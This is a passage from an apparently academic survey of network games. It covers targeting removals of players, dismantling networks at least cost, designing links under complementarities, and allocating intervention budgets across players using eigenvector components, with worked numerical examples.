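At β = −0.2, removing the star's hub lowers total activity by only 0.18, because the leaves increase their effort and offset more than half of the hub's lost 0.45. The drop is 0.39 if the planner has already removed one leaf, 0.67 after two, and 1 after all three, when no leaves remain to compensate.

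When players are rivals, choosing whom to remove one at a time can work badly even if all prices are equal. Suppose two rivals are linked with β = −0.9, so that each takes over most of what the other gives up. Each chooses an effort of 0.526. Removing one raises the other's effort to 1 and lowers total effort by only 0.05, while removing both lowers it by 1.05. Now add two unconnected players with standalone returns of 0.06. A planner who can remove two players and chooses them one at a time will remove the unconnected pair. Total effort then falls by 0.12, about 11% of the reduction from removing both rivals. In similar examples, this fraction can approach zero as β approaches −1.

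Competition can have this effect even among criminals who help their associates. In the 2004 game of Ballester and colleagues, everyone also competes for the same loot. If W is the discounted number of walks, total crime in their example is 0.8W/(1 + W). Crime always rises with W, so the best set to remove is the one that destroys the most walks, whatever the prices. But when W is large, crime barely changes with it, so the returns to removals need not diminish. In the network with the go-between, the best pair to remove is one contact from each group. The first arrest lowers W by 40.3 and crime by 0.007, while the second lowers W by only 26.9 but crime by 0.016. The 63% guarantee still holds for the walks destroyed but not for the crime prevented.

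The remaining players may also change their links after a removal. In *Targeting in Adaptive Networks*, Hiller (2020) lets them add links that benefit both sides and drop links that no longer benefit them. When competition is weak, the planner should remove as many players as allowed, starting with the best connected. The remaining players then drop links too, so a calculation that holds the network fixed understates the benefit. A planner who has to pay for removals and relies on that calculation could therefore reject a removal that was worth its price. Strong competition can have the opposite effect, because players who face fewer competitors may form new links. In a star, a planner who can remove two players may do better removing only one, and the best policy for a fixed network can be worse than doing nothing.

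### Breaking up the network at the lowest cost

Network scientists have studied unequal removal costs in network dismantling, where the aim is to break a network into separate pieces, none larger than a chosen size. Early methods looked for the smallest number of removals that would do this. Ren, Gleinig and colleagues (2018), in *Generalized Network Dismantling*, give each player a price and look for the cheapest set of players to remove. The planner in the network game instead has a fixed budget and looks for the best result within it.

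Ren and colleagues' method begins by dividing the network into two halves, assigning +1 to players in one half and −1 to those in the other. Each link between the halves adds a charge equal to the sum of its two players' prices, minus 1. Subtracting 1 avoids counting the link twice when players' prices equal their number of links. Finding the cheapest equal division is NP-hard, so the method allows any real numbers in place of +1 and −1. The solution is then the eigenvector for the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the links and prices, and the sign of each player's entry determines which half the player is in.

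To separate the two halves, the planner must remove at least one of the two players on every link that crosses the boundary. A standard algorithm finds a set of players that does this at no more than twice the lowest possible cost. The method then divides each half again until the pieces are small enough. A refined version also puts back any players who didn't need to be removed.

Ren and colleagues mostly set the price of removing a player equal to their current number of links, so the total cost is the share of all links that disappear. They test the method on networks ranging from 309 people in corruption cases to 1.63 million users of Pokec, an online social network. The table shows the cost of shrinking the largest connected piece to half its original size. The rival in each row is the best of the earlier methods they compare.

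| Network | Players | Cost with Ren and colleagues' method | Cost with the best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 754 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Corruption | 309 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Political blogs | 1,222 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Pokec | 1.63 million | 0.69 | 0.91 |

In a smaller social network, Min-Sum, a leading method for minimising the number of removals, reduces the largest piece to 80% of its original size by removing only 5% of the users. But these users are hubs with 40% of the links. Removing users at random until 40% of the links are gone reduces the largest piece to about 75%, so Min-Sum does worse than chance when cost is measured by the links removed. Ren and colleagues' method reaches 62% at the same cost, or 80% at half the cost. In the world airport network, where they base the cost of closing an airport on its passenger traffic, their method reaches 80% by closing airports with 6% of all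 traffic, compared with 25% for Min-Sum.

The comparison favours the new method, since the other methods were designed for equal prices. When prices are equal, Ren and colleagues describe their results as better than or comparable to those of the other methods. The prices are also assumptions. A price equal to a player's current number of links is unrealistic for an arrest, because it falls as the player's neighbours are removed. A planner who pays 3 to remove the star's hub could then remove all the leaves for nothing.

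Even so, *Human Trafficking in Mexico* (2022) applies the method to a trafficking network. The first target has close to the average number of links but is crucial to communication among the others.

A network may have many sets of players whose removal would break it up about equally well, so a planner can compare their prices and take the cheapest. Musciotto and Miccichè (2023), in *Exploring the landscape of dismantling strategies based on the community structure*, find such sets by removing players who connect different communities, because different runs of the community detection algorithms lead to different targets. *Ensemble approach for generalized network dismantling* (2019) searches for alternatives by starting Ren and colleagues' eigenvector calculation from different points.

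Dismantling suits problems in which the harm comes from the connection itself, such as a computer virus that spreads from machine to machine. It needs no estimate of β or of standalone returns. But it ignores how much effort the remaining players choose, so it can lead to the wrong target when the aim is to reduce activity. In the star with a hub price of 2, a leaf price of 1 and a budget of 2, a planner who wants the smallest pieces removes the hub, which leaves three isolated players with a total activity of 3. Removing two leaves would keep a connected pair but reduce total activity to 2.5.

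The difference is larger in the network with the go-between. To make the largest piece as small as possible with two removals, a planner must remove the go-between and one other player, which leaves groups of five and four. The two groups' total activity at β = 0.2 is 35.0. Removing the best pair for reducing activity leaves all nine remaining players connected, but their total activity is only 24.4. The size of a piece is a poor guide to its activity because the number of links inside it also matters. Five fully linked players have a total activity of 25, while a hub with four leaves, also a single piece of five, has 7.9.

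The choice of centrality measure also depends on the aim of the intervention. In *Network Topology Evaluation and Dismantling*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared dismantling methods on artificial networks and eleven real communication networks, and found that removing players by eigenvector centrality worked no better than random removal. But the same measure is a good guide to targeting incentives for a planner with a large budget who wants to raise welfare.

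Cutting links one at a time gives the planner finer control than removing players. Peng, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling Explosive Vulnerability of Networks through Edge Collective Behavior*, measure cost by the number of links cut, as Ren and colleagues do, but remove a single link at each step instead of all the links of one player. For dismantling, cutting the star's three links is as good as removing the hub at a price of 3, since either leaves only isolated players. A planner who wants less activity should still prefer removing the hub, because that also eliminates the hub's own remaining effort.

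## Which new links are worth paying for?

A ministry that wants more joint research can pay for introductions, shared laboratories or travel to link unconnected firms. Suppose the four players of the example start without links. Each chooses an effort of 1, so total activity is 4. Linking the hub to one leaf raises the total by 0.50, linking it to a second adds another 0.63, and linking it to the third adds another 0.78.

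Now suppose each link costs the planner the equivalent of 0.6 units of activity. One link adds only 0.50 units, and two links add 1.13, which is less than their combined cost of 1.2. Three links add 1.91 and cost 1.8, so buying all three is worthwhile. A planner who considers one link at a time, and buys only links that cover their own cost, therefore buys none.

The gains grow because a new link creates every walk that uses it, and there are more such walks when the players at its ends have other links. Under complements, adding other links therefore never lowers the value of a given link. This property, called supermodularity, is the reverse of the diminishing returns that hold for removals.

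The property applies to a given link, so the next link the planner adds may still add less than the last one. Suppose the planner links the hub to two leaves and then links those leaves to each other. This third link adds 0.87. The best fourth link, from the triangle to the remaining player, adds only 0.86, because that player has no other contacts to pass the encouragement on to. Belhaj, Bervoets and Deroïan (2016) mention in *Efficient networks in games with local complementarities* that they found a network in which any new link would add less to total utility than any existing link contributes. The triangle with a fourth, unlinked player is a small example. A planner who stopped at the triangle because returns seemed to be falling would miss a fifth link that adds 1.26 and a sixth that adds 1.88.

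### Why the guarantees for removals fail

The 63% guarantee for choosing removals one at a time relies on the joint effect of the best targets being at most the sum of their separate effects. For new links, the joint effect is at least that sum. Each of the star's three links would add 0.50 on its own, for a sum of 1.50, but together they add 1.91. The planner therefore can't add up the values of single links to get an upper limit on what a budget could achieve.

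Choosing links one at a time can lose much of the possible gain. Suppose the planner has money for six links. It can link any two of four players whose standalone returns are 1, or link the two players in any of six separate pairs whose standalone returns are 1.01. No other links are possible. At β = 0.2, a first link among the four adds 0.500 and a link within a pair adds 0.505, so a planner who always takes the best next link joins all six pairs and gains 3.03. Buying all six links among the four players instead would gain 6. At β = 0.3, choosing one link at a time achieves 14% of the best gain, and this fraction approaches zero as β approaches 1/3.

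The budget makes it hard to find the best set of links. Without a budget, the planner would look for the set with the highest activity net of cost, which standard algorithms for submodular minimisation can find in a reasonable time even when every link has its own price. Those algorithms no longer apply when the planner can afford only some of the links it wants, and maximising a supermodular function under a budget is NP-hard in general.

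### At a constant price, all links or none

Belhaj and colleagues prove that when every link has the same price and the planner can buy any number of them, the best network is either empty or complete. For each number of links among the four players, the table shows the best arrangement and what is left after paying 0.9 per link.

| Links | Best arrangement | Total activity | Gain over no links, minus cost |
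|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No links | 4.00 | 0 |
| 1 | One pair | 4.50 | −0.40 |
| 2 | One player joined to two others | 5.13 | −0.67 |
| 3 | Triangle | 6.00 | −0.70 |
| 4 | Triangle, with the fourth player joined to one corner | 6.86 | −0.74 |
| 5 | Every link but one | 8.13 | −0.38 |
| 6 | Every link | 10.00 | 0.60 |

Things get worse until the fourth link, and only the complete network pays.

The proof compares two players, one of whom has links that the other lacks. Giving the second player the same links adds more to total activity than the first player's links contribute. In the star, the hub's links to the second and third leaves contribute 1.41, while linking the first leaf to those two leaves adds 2.22. If the hub's links were worth their price, so are the new ones, and the same reasoning applies until no links are missing. The argument also holds if each further link costs less than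 the one before. If further links cost more, the planner may do best to add only some of the missing links.

Belhaj and colleagues state that, for total welfare, the complete network is best whenever its welfare exceeds its cost. This condition is slightly too loose because it ignores the welfare of the empty network, where each player still earns ½ in their model. In the example, the complete network has a welfare of 12.5 and the empty one 2, so the planner should pay at most 10.5 for all six links. That is 1.75 per link, rather than the 2.08 their condition allows.

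Increasing returns favour concentrating a fixed budget on one group. Suppose there are two separate groups of four players and enough money for six links. Building a triangle in each group raises total activity by 4, while building all six links in one group raises it by 6.

The same returns make the forecast sensitive to small errors in the estimated spillover, β. A fully linked group of five has a total activity of 25 at β = 0.2 and 31.25 at β = 0.21, so a 5% error in β changes the predicted total by a quarter. A fully linked group of six has no equilibrium at β = 0.2. Belhaj and colleagues rule this out by assuming that β is below 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of players.

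### Arranging a fixed number of links

If all links cost the same, the budget determines the number of links, and the planner chooses where to place them. In an earlier working paper, *Network Design under Local Complementarities*, Belhaj, Bervoets and Deroïan show that in this case the networks with the highest total activity and those with the highest total utility are all nested split graphs.

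In a nested split graph, a player who is linked to j is also linked to everyone else with at least as many links as j. So for any two players, one is linked to all of the other's contacts, ignoring any link between the two. Examples include the star, the complete network, and a triangle with an isolated player.

Four players can arrange three links in only three ways.

| Arrangement | Walks of two steps | Walks of three steps | Total activity | Welfare |
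|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle and an isolated player | 12 | 24 | 6.00 | 4.67 |
| Star | 12 | 18 | 5.91 | 4.44 |
| Path | 10 | 16 | 5.79 | 4.22 |

The path is the only one that is not nested. Call its players P, Q, R and S, in order. Q is linked to P but R is not, and R is linked to S but Q is not. The 2016 paper shows that a planner can improve any such network with a "neighbourhood switch". The planner picks two players and transfers to the more active one all the contacts that only the less active one has. Here Q and R are equally active, so either may receive the other's contact. Replacing S's link to R with a link to Q turns the path into a star.

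To see why activity rises, let Q and R adjust first while the others keep their old efforts. Q's effort rises by 0.219, to 1.798, and R's falls by the same amount, to 1.360. Their combined effort is unchanged but more unequally split, which raises the sum of squares and so total welfare. P and S then respond to Q's higher effort by each raising their own by 0.044. All later adjustments are upward, until Q reaches 1.818 and the other three reach 1.364. Only R ends up doing less than before. The same steps work in general because every contact the losing player keeps is also a contact of the gaining player, so that contact gains at least as much from the gaining player as it loses from the other.

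Moving only some of the links removes this protection. A move that passes the link-replacement test raises total activity but can still lower welfare. Belhaj and colleagues give an example with 25 players and 59 links at β = 0.03. The planner moves a link from a member of a fully linked group to the centre of a star, whose activity is 0.005 higher. Everyone in the star gains, but the group's members lose more. Harkins rules this out by requiring the new contact to be at least as active as the old one and to have at least as high a gain in welfare per unit of standalone return.

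Belhaj and colleagues find that, in a nine-player network at β = 0.19, the best switch moves two links away from the key player and leaves the two lowest contributors where they are.

### Stars or tight groups

Nesting rules out the path but not the triangle or the star. When β is close to zero, long walks hardly matter, so the best network is the one with the most two-step walks. The number of these walks equals the sum of the squares of the players' numbers of links. The triangle and the star tie at 12, but the triangle is better because it has more three-step walks.

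With more players, the choice is between two shapes. A quasi-star links one player to everyone, then a second player to as many others as the remaining links allow, and so on. A quasi-complete network fully links the largest possible group and uses any leftover links to connect one more player to it. When β is near zero, the quasi-star is best if there are few links and the quasi-complete network is best if there are many, with the switch at around half of all possible links.

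Stronger spillovers (higher β) favour densely linked groups. With seven players and eight links, the quasi-star has slightly higher activity at β = 0.01, but the quasi-complete network has higher activity from about β = 0.05. At β = 0.2, activity is 16.62 in the quasi-complete network and 15.36 in the quasi-star. Belhaj and colleagues compared all nested split graphs with up to 24 players by simulation and found the same pattern when there were few links. When there were many, the quasi-complete network was best at every β. For intermediate numbers of links, more complicated nested networks were sometimes best, and the paper leaves the general problem unsolved.

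### Links that differ in price or strength

Belhaj and colleagues study networks in which some players cost more to connect than others. Each player has a linking type, and a link costs more when either player it joins has a higher type. The best network is still a nested split graph, and players who are cheaper to connect have at least as many links as those who cost more.

The shape of the best network depends on which of the two linked players sets the price. If the player with the lower type sets it, the best network has a core of well-connected players to whom everyone else is attached. Suppose a hub has type 0.5 and each of three leaves has type 2, so that links to the hub cost 0.5 and links between leaves cost 2. A planner who wants activity should then buy the star, which costs 1.5 and gains 1.91. If the player with the higher type sets the price, the planner should link everyone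 within one group and leave the other players out. With three players of type 0.6 and one of type 3, the triangle costs 1.8 and gains 2, while each link to the fourth player would cost 3.

Li (2023), in *Designing weighted and directed networks under complementarities*, lets links differ in strength and run in one direction only, so a senior researcher may influence a junior one without being influenced in return. He also allows the planner's objective to be concave, so extra effort counts for less when it comes from a player who is already active. The neighbourhood switch makes effort more unequal, so the welfare argument for it does not apply to such a planner. Li instead uses the conditions that each link's strength must satisfy at the optimum, and finds that the best networks are a generalised kind of nested split graph.

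A short calculation shows why nesting survives. Slightly strengthening j's influence on i raises the objective, per unit of strength, by

β × vᵢ × aⱼ

where vᵢ is what a small increase in i's standalone return is worth to the planner. If every unit of strength costs the same, the planner should build those links for which this product exceeds the shadow price of the budget. Anyone active enough to be worth linking to a player with a low vᵢ is then also worth linking to a player with a higher one. A concave objective changes the values vᵢ but leaves the product as it is.

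The best choice of links depends heavily on whether their strength is limited. Harkins shows that if two-way links have no limit, the planner should put all the available strength into a single pair. With four players, putting three units of strength into one pair gives a total activity of 7, compared with 6 when the same three units are spread evenly over a triangle. This advice assumes that a collaboration three times as intense has three times the spillover.

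### Building one link at a time

A planner with an annual budget may be able to afford only one link a year, so the intermediate networks matter as well as the final one. In *Sequential Network Design*, Sun, Zhao and Zhou (2024) study a planner who starts with an empty network and adds one link per period to maximise a weighted sum of the benefits in all periods. For any weights, there is a best plan in which the network is a nested split graph at every stage.

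The proof starts with a plan that leaves this class and finds the first pair of players whose contacts are no longer nested, meaning that each has a contact the other lacks. From that period on, it redirects the second player's new links to the first player, except where the first player already has a link to the same contact. Each network in the revised plan is at least as good as the one it replaces, and the planner can still build the networks in order, one link at a time. Repeating this step eliminates every such pair.

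A short-sighted planner, who always adds the link with the largest immediate gain, builds a quasi-complete network at every stage. The table for four players shows this sequence. The planner doesn't always end with the best network. With seven players, eight links and β = 0.01, the final network has a sum of squared actions of 7.3370, compared with 7.3374 for the quasi-star. The difference is negligible, and at β = 0.2 the short-sighted planner builds the best network.

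This success depends on starting with no links and being free to add any link. Sun and colleagues showed that choosing links one at a time fell short in two rings, which already had eight links. In the example with six pairs, most links could not be added.

Sun and colleagues show that when each link has a maximum strength of 1 and the aim is to maximize total activity, the best plan completes one link before starting another. Total activity is convex in link strengths, so the second half of a link adds more than the first. When the aim is to maximize welfare, the best plan may include a few partial links, but no player has more than one of them.

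### Buying links to reach a chosen equilibrium

In the linear game, every new link changes effort a little. But some decisions are all-or-nothing, such as whether to vaccinate or report a crime. In *Inducing Equilibria in Networked Public Goods Games through Network Structure Modification*, Kempe, Yu and Vorobeychik (2020) study a planner who changes links to influence such decisions.

Each player either invests or does not. A player's payoff is gᵢ(number of investors among the player and their neighbours), minus a cost cᵢ if the player invests. The function gᵢ never decreases, so neighbours who invest never hurt a player. Its shape determines how the player responds to them. If gᵢ is convex, the player invests when at least a certain number of neighbours do. If it is concave, the player invests when at most a certain number do, as with a tool that friends can share. If it is S-shaped, the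 player invests when the number is within a certain range.

Each pair of players has a price for adding the link between them if it is missing, or cutting it if it exists. The total price of the planner's changes must not exceed the budget. A price can be zero, or infinite to rule a change out. The planner may want investment from everyone, from exactly a given set of players, from at least a given set, or from at least a given number.

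Nested networks can be a poor choice in this game. Suppose four players start with no links, and each invests if at least two neighbours do. Three links allow three players to invest if they form a triangle, but none if they form a star. Four links allow all four players to invest if they form a ring, but only three if they form a nested network in which the fourth player is linked to one corner of a triangle. In the linear game with β = 0.2, this nested network does better than the ring, with total action of 6.86 compared with 6.67.

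When the planner wants everyone to invest, only each player's number of links matters. If each player's acceptable numbers form an unbroken range, Kempe and colleagues can quickly find the cheapest changes that bring every player into range. They turn the task into a matching problem, extending a construction that William Tutte published in 1954. Tutte's version only cuts links and gives each player one slot for every link that must go. The algorithm must pair off all the slots and both ends of every link. Pairing a link's two ends with each other keeps the link, while pairing them with slots of the two players cuts it, and each end then carries half the price. The extended version adds similar slots for new links and spare partners for slots that a player need not use. A standard algorithm then finds the cheapest complete pairing.

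A planner who wants exactly a given set of players to invest can proceed in two steps. First, the planner changes links between the set and outsiders, at the lowest possible cost, until no outsider wants to invest. Links among outsiders don't matter. Second, the planner applies the same matching method to the links inside the set.

The problem becomes NP-hard when the planner wants at least a given set of players, or at least a given number, to invest, because the planner must then also work out who the other investors will be. If one investing neighbour is enough to make a player stop, no two investors can be neighbours. Finding a large group of players who are not neighbours of one another is a classic hard problem, even when the planner cannot change any links. With convex payoffs and a fixed network, the largest group of investors is easy to find by repeatedly striking out players with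 too few investing neighbours. That case becomes hard when the planner can choose links, even if every new link costs 1 and cuts are free. If the numbers of investing neighbours at which a player will invest can have gaps, such as 0 or 4 but nothing in between, even getting everyone to invest is hard.

A successful plan guarantees only that the desired outcome is one equilibrium. In the ring of four, nobody investing is also an equilibrium, so the planner could pay for all four links and see no change in behaviour.

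The model also assumes that the total cost is the sum of the individual link prices, which Kempe and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. A community meeting creates many links at once for a single cost. This difference matters most where links reinforce one another. In the linear game, suppose a meeting costs 1.9 and links three of the four unlinked players to one another. It is worth holding because it raises total activity by 2. If the three links were instead sold separately at a third of that price each, the first would not be worth buying on its own.

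## How does the method of Galeotti, Golub and Goyal spread a budget across players?

Galeotti and colleagues work out how a planner should divide a budget among all the players in a fixed network. The budget pays only for changes in each player's standalone return from acting, and their model puts no price on a link or on the removal of a player. In their conclusion, they leave interventions that change the network to further work.

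The planner chooses new standalone returns b to

maximise W = w Σᵢ aᵢ², subject to a = b + βGa and Σᵢ(bᵢ − b̂ᵢ)² ≤ C

The constant w converts squared actions into welfare. It is ½ in the investment game and −1 in the snow-clearing game.

The squared cost makes it better to spread the budget across players, so the planner doesn't have to search through sets of targets the way it does for removals. Standard software finds the eigenvectors of G, which leaves one equation in one unknown to solve.

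### From players to components

The method works with principal components instead of players, because the planner can assess each component separately.

The components are numbered from the largest eigenvalue, λ₁, to the smallest, λₙ, and each is scaled so that the squares of its entries add up to 1. The amount of a component in a list of returns is the sum, over all players, of the player's return times the player's entry in the component. Let pₖ be the amount of component k in the status quo b̂.

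In the star, the first component has entries of 0.707 for the hub and 0.408 for each leaf, and the status quo has a coefficient of 1.932 on it. The last component has entries of 0.707 for the hub and −0.408 for each leaf, and the status quo has a coefficient of −0.518 on it. The two remaining components raise some leaves and lower others. The status quo has a coefficient of zero on both because all the leaves start with the same return.

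In equilibrium, the amount of component k in the actions is 1/(1 − βλₖ) times the amount in the returns. The components are at right angles to one another, so by Pythagoras's theorem a sum of squares over players equals the sum of squares over components. In the star, the four players each have a return of 1, so their squared returns sum to 4, and the squares of the components give the same total, 1.932² + 0.518² = 4. Welfare and cost are both sums of squares, so each splits into one term per component.

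Let xₖ be the proportional change in component k, so that its amount goes from pₖ to pₖ(1 + xₖ). The problem becomes

maximise w Σₖ αₖpₖ²(1 + xₖ)², subject to Σₖ pₖ²xₖ² ≤ C

where αₖ = 1/(1 − βλₖ)² is the square of the amplification factor.

At the best plan, the last bit of money must bring in the same welfare whichever component it goes to. Apart from a common factor of 2pₖ², the marginal return from changing component k is wαₖ(1 + xₖ). The marginal cost is xₖ, which the shadow price μ converts into welfare. Setting the two equal gives

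wαₖ(1 + xₖ) = μxₖ, and so xₖ = wαₖ/(μ − wαₖ)

Only μ is still unknown, and the budget determines it:

Σₖ (wαₖ/(μ − wαₖ))² pₖ² = C

The left side falls as μ rises, so exactly one value of μ above every wαₖ uses up the budget.

### The star with a budget of 1

For the star, α is 2.341 for the first component and 0.552 for the last. With w = ½ and C = 1, the budget equation is

(1.170/(μ − 1.170))² × 3.732 + (0.276/(μ − 0.276))² × 0.268 = 1

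Its solution is μ = 3.434. The planner then increases the first component by 52% and the last by 9%, which changes them by 0.999 and −0.045. For the individual players, this means the hub's return rises by 0.707 × (0.999 − 0.045) = 0.674 and each leaf's by 0.408 × (0.999 + 0.045) = 0.426. The hub accounts for 45% of the cost and each leaf for 18%.

Welfare rises from 4.44 to 10.14. The table compares this with other ways of spending the same budget.

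| How the planner spends a budget of 1 | Rise in hub's return | Rise in each leaf's return | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on the hub | 1 | 0 | 8.16 |
| In proportion to number of links | 0.87 | 0.29 | 9.85 |
| Equally | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.99 |
| In proportion to Katz-Bonacich centrality | 0.61 | 0.46 | 10.12 |
| In proportion to eigenvector centrality | 0.71 | 0.41 | 10.13 |
| Best plan | 0.67 | 0.43 | 10.14 |

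Splitting the budget equally captures 97% of the possible gain in welfare, while concentrating it on the most influential player captures 65%. Allocating it by number of links does worse than an equal split, because it gives the hub three times as much as a leaf, and the best split gives the hub only about 1.6 times as much.

### Theorem 1 and the order of the components

Galeotti and colleagues state the solution in terms of direction. They measure how closely two lists of numbers point the same way by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if one list is a positive multiple of the other and 0 if they are at right angles. According to their Theorem 1, the similarity between the best intervention and component k is proportional to

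(similarity between b̂ and component k) × wαₖ/(μ − wαₖ)

The first factor arises because welfare depends on the square of each component, so adding a given amount to a component raises welfare more if the status quo already contains a lot of it. For example, going from 3 to 4 increases the square by 7, while going from 0 to 1 increases it by 1. The second factor reflects amplification and the budget.

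Dividing the intervention's similarity to a component by the status quo's similarity to it removes the first factor. By Corollary 1, the size of this ratio is greatest for the first component under complements and falls steadily to the last, while under substitutes the order is reversed. A stronger spillover makes the differences larger. The order applies only to the ratios, so if the status quo closely resembles the second component, a planner with a small budget may put more money into that component than into the first, even under complements.

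The high components describe the broad structure of a network. Galeotti and colleagues illustrate this with a ring of 14 players. The first component moves everyone together, and the second raises one half of the ring while lowering the other. Lower components change sign more often, and the last changes sign from each player to the next. An intervention has more effect when it moves neighbours together if their actions are complements, or in opposite directions if they are substitutes.

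The theorem also assumes that the status quo contains some of every component. In the star, the status quo contains none of the two components that share the eigenvalue 0, but this doesn't matter because the best plan spends nothing on them. *Stochastic Graphon Games with Interventions* proves a version of the theorem that allows repeated eigenvalues. Its large-budget result requires only that the largest or smallest eigenvalue, whichever is relevant, occur once.

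A component missing from the status quo still matters if the game amplifies it most. Suppose two players have a link, β = −0.2, and both standalone returns are 1. The most amplified component raises one player's return and lowers the other's, and the status quo contains none of it. Up to a budget of 1.28, the planner should raise both returns equally. Beyond that, all additional money should go into widening the gap between them. With a budget of 2, the best plan raises one player's return by 1.4 and the other's by 0.2, for a welfare of 2.81, compared with 2.78 if both rise by 1. The optimal plan therefore treats identical players unequally, though welfare is the same whichever player gets more.

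### Substitutes, and effort that cannot be negative

In the star with β = −0.2 and a budget of 0.373, the best plan for the investment game lowers the hub's return from 1 to 0.8 and raises each leaf's from 1 to 1.333. Welfare rises from 1.34 to 2.67, compared with 2.29 for an equal split of the budget. The planner spends part of the budget discouraging the hub, the best-connected player, because its effort would reduce the effort of the three leaves.

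At this budget the hub's effort reaches zero, and with any more money the formula makes it negative. The model allows this, but hours of work or research spending cannot fall below zero. Galeotti and colleagues note that if actions have to be non-negative, their solution applies only up to some budget, and in this star that budget is fairly small. With 1.33 to spend, the planner could raise each leaf's return to 1.667 and leave the hub's at 1. The hub would then choose zero effort anyway, so the planner would have no reason to pay to discourage it.

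In the snow-clearing game, the planner wants people to have less to do, and the council lowers a resident's standalone return by clearing more of the snow outside their house. With β = −0.2 and a budget of 1, the council should lower the hub's return by 0.36 and each leaf's by 0.54. The leaves get more help because they have only one neighbour to rely on and do most of the shovelling. The sum of squared actions falls from 2.69 to 0.60, compared with 0.67 if the council lowers every return by 0.5.

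With enough money, this planner could reduce every standalone return to zero, and nobody would need to shovel. That costs Σᵢ b̂ᵢ², the squared norm of b̂, which is 4 in the star. Assumption 3 excludes this case from the theorem. The published version of the assumption mistakenly requires C to be below the norm itself, which is 2 in the star. The bound should be the squared norm, as in the text just before the assumption and in the proof. *Stochastic Graphon Games with Interventions* also uses the squared norm.

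### When welfare is not a sum of squares

The derivation assumes that welfare is proportional to the sum of squared actions, which Galeotti and colleagues call Property A. Smoking among friends violates this assumption because each person's smoking directly harms the others. The paper's supplement extends the solution to welfare that also depends on total activity and its square, provided that every player's links have the same total strength.

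Under that condition, the first component has the same entry for everyone, and total activity depends on the returns only through this component. The other components keep the formula xₖ = wαₖ/(μ − wαₖ), with w redefined. The formula for the first component gains an extra term that can reverse its sign.

Suppose two friends are linked, with β = 0.2 and standalone returns of 1, so each smokes 1.25. If each unit one friend smokes lowers the other's payoff by γ, a small rise in both friends' smoking changes each friend's payoff by 1.25 − γ per unit. The planner should therefore encourage smoking if γ is below 1.25 and discourage it if γ is above. Encouraging smoking can raise payoffs in this model because friends who smoke make smoking more enjoyable for each other.

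Even under complements, the planner should put nearly all of a large budget into the second component rather than the first if welfare falls steeply enough with the square of total activity. This raises some players' activity and lowers others' without changing the total.

### Small and large budgets

Proposition 1 covers very small and very large budgets. When the budget is very small, μ is very large, and xₖ is almost exactly proportional to αₖ. This means that the planner changes each player's return in proportion to the welfare gained from a small increase in it. In the star, the hub's return therefore changes by 1.53 times as much as a leaf's.

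As the budget grows under complements, μ falls towards wα₁ without reaching it, so the change in the first component grows without limit. Every other xₖ stays below αₖ/(α₁ − αₖ) at any budget. The intervention therefore moves closer to the direction of the first component, and the changes in returns become closer to proportional to eigenvector centrality. Under substitutes, the last component dominates in the same way.

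The table shows the change for the star under complements.

| Budget | Rise in hub's return | Rise in each leaf's return | Hub relative to leaf | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.066 | 0.043 | 1.53 | 23.8 |
| 1 | 0.674 | 0.426 | 1.58 | 3.43 |
| 10 | 2.172 | 1.327 | 1.64 | 1.89 |
| 100 | 6.980 | 4.134 | 1.69 | 1.40 |
| No limit | – | – | 1.73 | 1.17 |

The shadow price is useful in this problem, unlike in the removal problem, where it was zero at most budgets. At a budget of 1, a little more money would add welfare at a rate of 3.43 per unit. The rate is very high at small budgets because small changes cost little. It levels off at 1.17 because the rising value of extra effort eventually matches the rising cost of changing returns.

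*Price Regulation and Network Spillovers* (2025) applies a similar decomposition to a regulator who adjusts a firm's prices to benefit consumers, subject to a minimum profit for the firm instead of a budget. It attributes the simplicity of Galeotti and colleagues' large-budget solution to status quo returns becoming negligible relative to the intervention. Galeotti and colleagues point out that in the extreme case, where everyone's status quo return is zero, the planner puts the entire budget into one component, however large or small the budget is.

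### When one component is enough

Galeotti and colleagues call an intervention simple if it spends the whole budget C on the first component under complements, or on the last under substitutes. Each player's return then changes by √C times the player's entry in that component. Reversing the signs of all of an eigenvector's entries gives another valid eigenvector, so the planner has to choose the version that points the same way as the status quo.

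A simple intervention requires only the network and the sign of β. The planner doesn't need the exact value of β or each player's standalone return, which may be hard to learn. Proposition 2 says how large the budget must be for this shortcut to work when w is positive. Under complements, the best plan's welfare exceeds the simple plan's by less than a fraction ε if

C > (2‖b̂‖²/ε) × (α₂/(α₁ − α₂))²

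where ‖b̂‖² is the sum of squared status quo returns. The cosine similarity between the best intervention and the first component is then above √(1 − ε). Under substitutes, αₙ replaces α₁ and αₙ₋₁ replaces α₂.

The proof uses the fact that each xₖ beyond the first is below α₂/(α₁ − α₂), so the planner never spends more than ‖b̂‖² × (α₂/(α₁ − α₂))² outside the first component. This ceiling doesn't depend on the budget C, so the share of money spent there shrinks towards zero as C grows. In the star, the best plan never puts more than 0.026 into the last component, even with a budget in the millions.

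The bound is valid but can greatly overstate the budget needed. For the star, it requires a budget of 445 to guarantee that the simple plan comes within 1% of the best, but the plan is already within 0.1% at a budget of 1. The gap is this large because the bound treats all of b̂ as if it lay outside the first component, while in the star 93% of ‖b̂‖² lies within it.

Brown and Patange (2020), in *Targeted Intervention in Random Graphs*, simulated simple interventions on household networks in 20 South Indian villages, with every standalone return set to 1. Of the simple interventions they tried, changing returns in proportion to eigenvector centrality did best, but changing them in proportion to a household's number of links came very close. The star shows that the two won't perform so similarly in every network.

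They also prove that if α₁ is much larger than α₂, an intervention that points well away from the best one does badly by comparison, however large the budget. Spending more doesn't make up for poor targeting, because the best plan improves just as fast. In the star, an equal split achieves 98.6% of the best plan's welfare at a budget of 1, but this falls to about 95% as the budget grows.

### Two hubs and a budget of 500

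Galeotti and colleagues illustrate the large-budget result with a network of 11 players. Two hubs are linked to an intermediate player, and the other eight players surround the hubs. The budget is 500, about 125 times ‖b̂‖², and β is 0.1 in one version and −0.1 in the other.

Under complements, the best intervention raises everyone's return, roughly in proportion to eigenvector centrality. If each hub has four leaves, the first component has entries of 0.50 for each hub, 0.41 for the intermediate player and 0.20 for each leaf. A simple plan would raise their returns by about 11.2, 9.1 and 4.6. The intermediate player has only two links, but both lead to hubs, so its return rises twice as much as a leaf's.

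Under substitutes, the intervention divides the players into two sets, with most links running between them, and raises returns in one set while lowering them in the other. In this network every link has a hub at one end, so the hubs form one set and everyone else forms the other. The changes are the same size as before, but the hubs' returns now move in the opposite direction from everyone else's.

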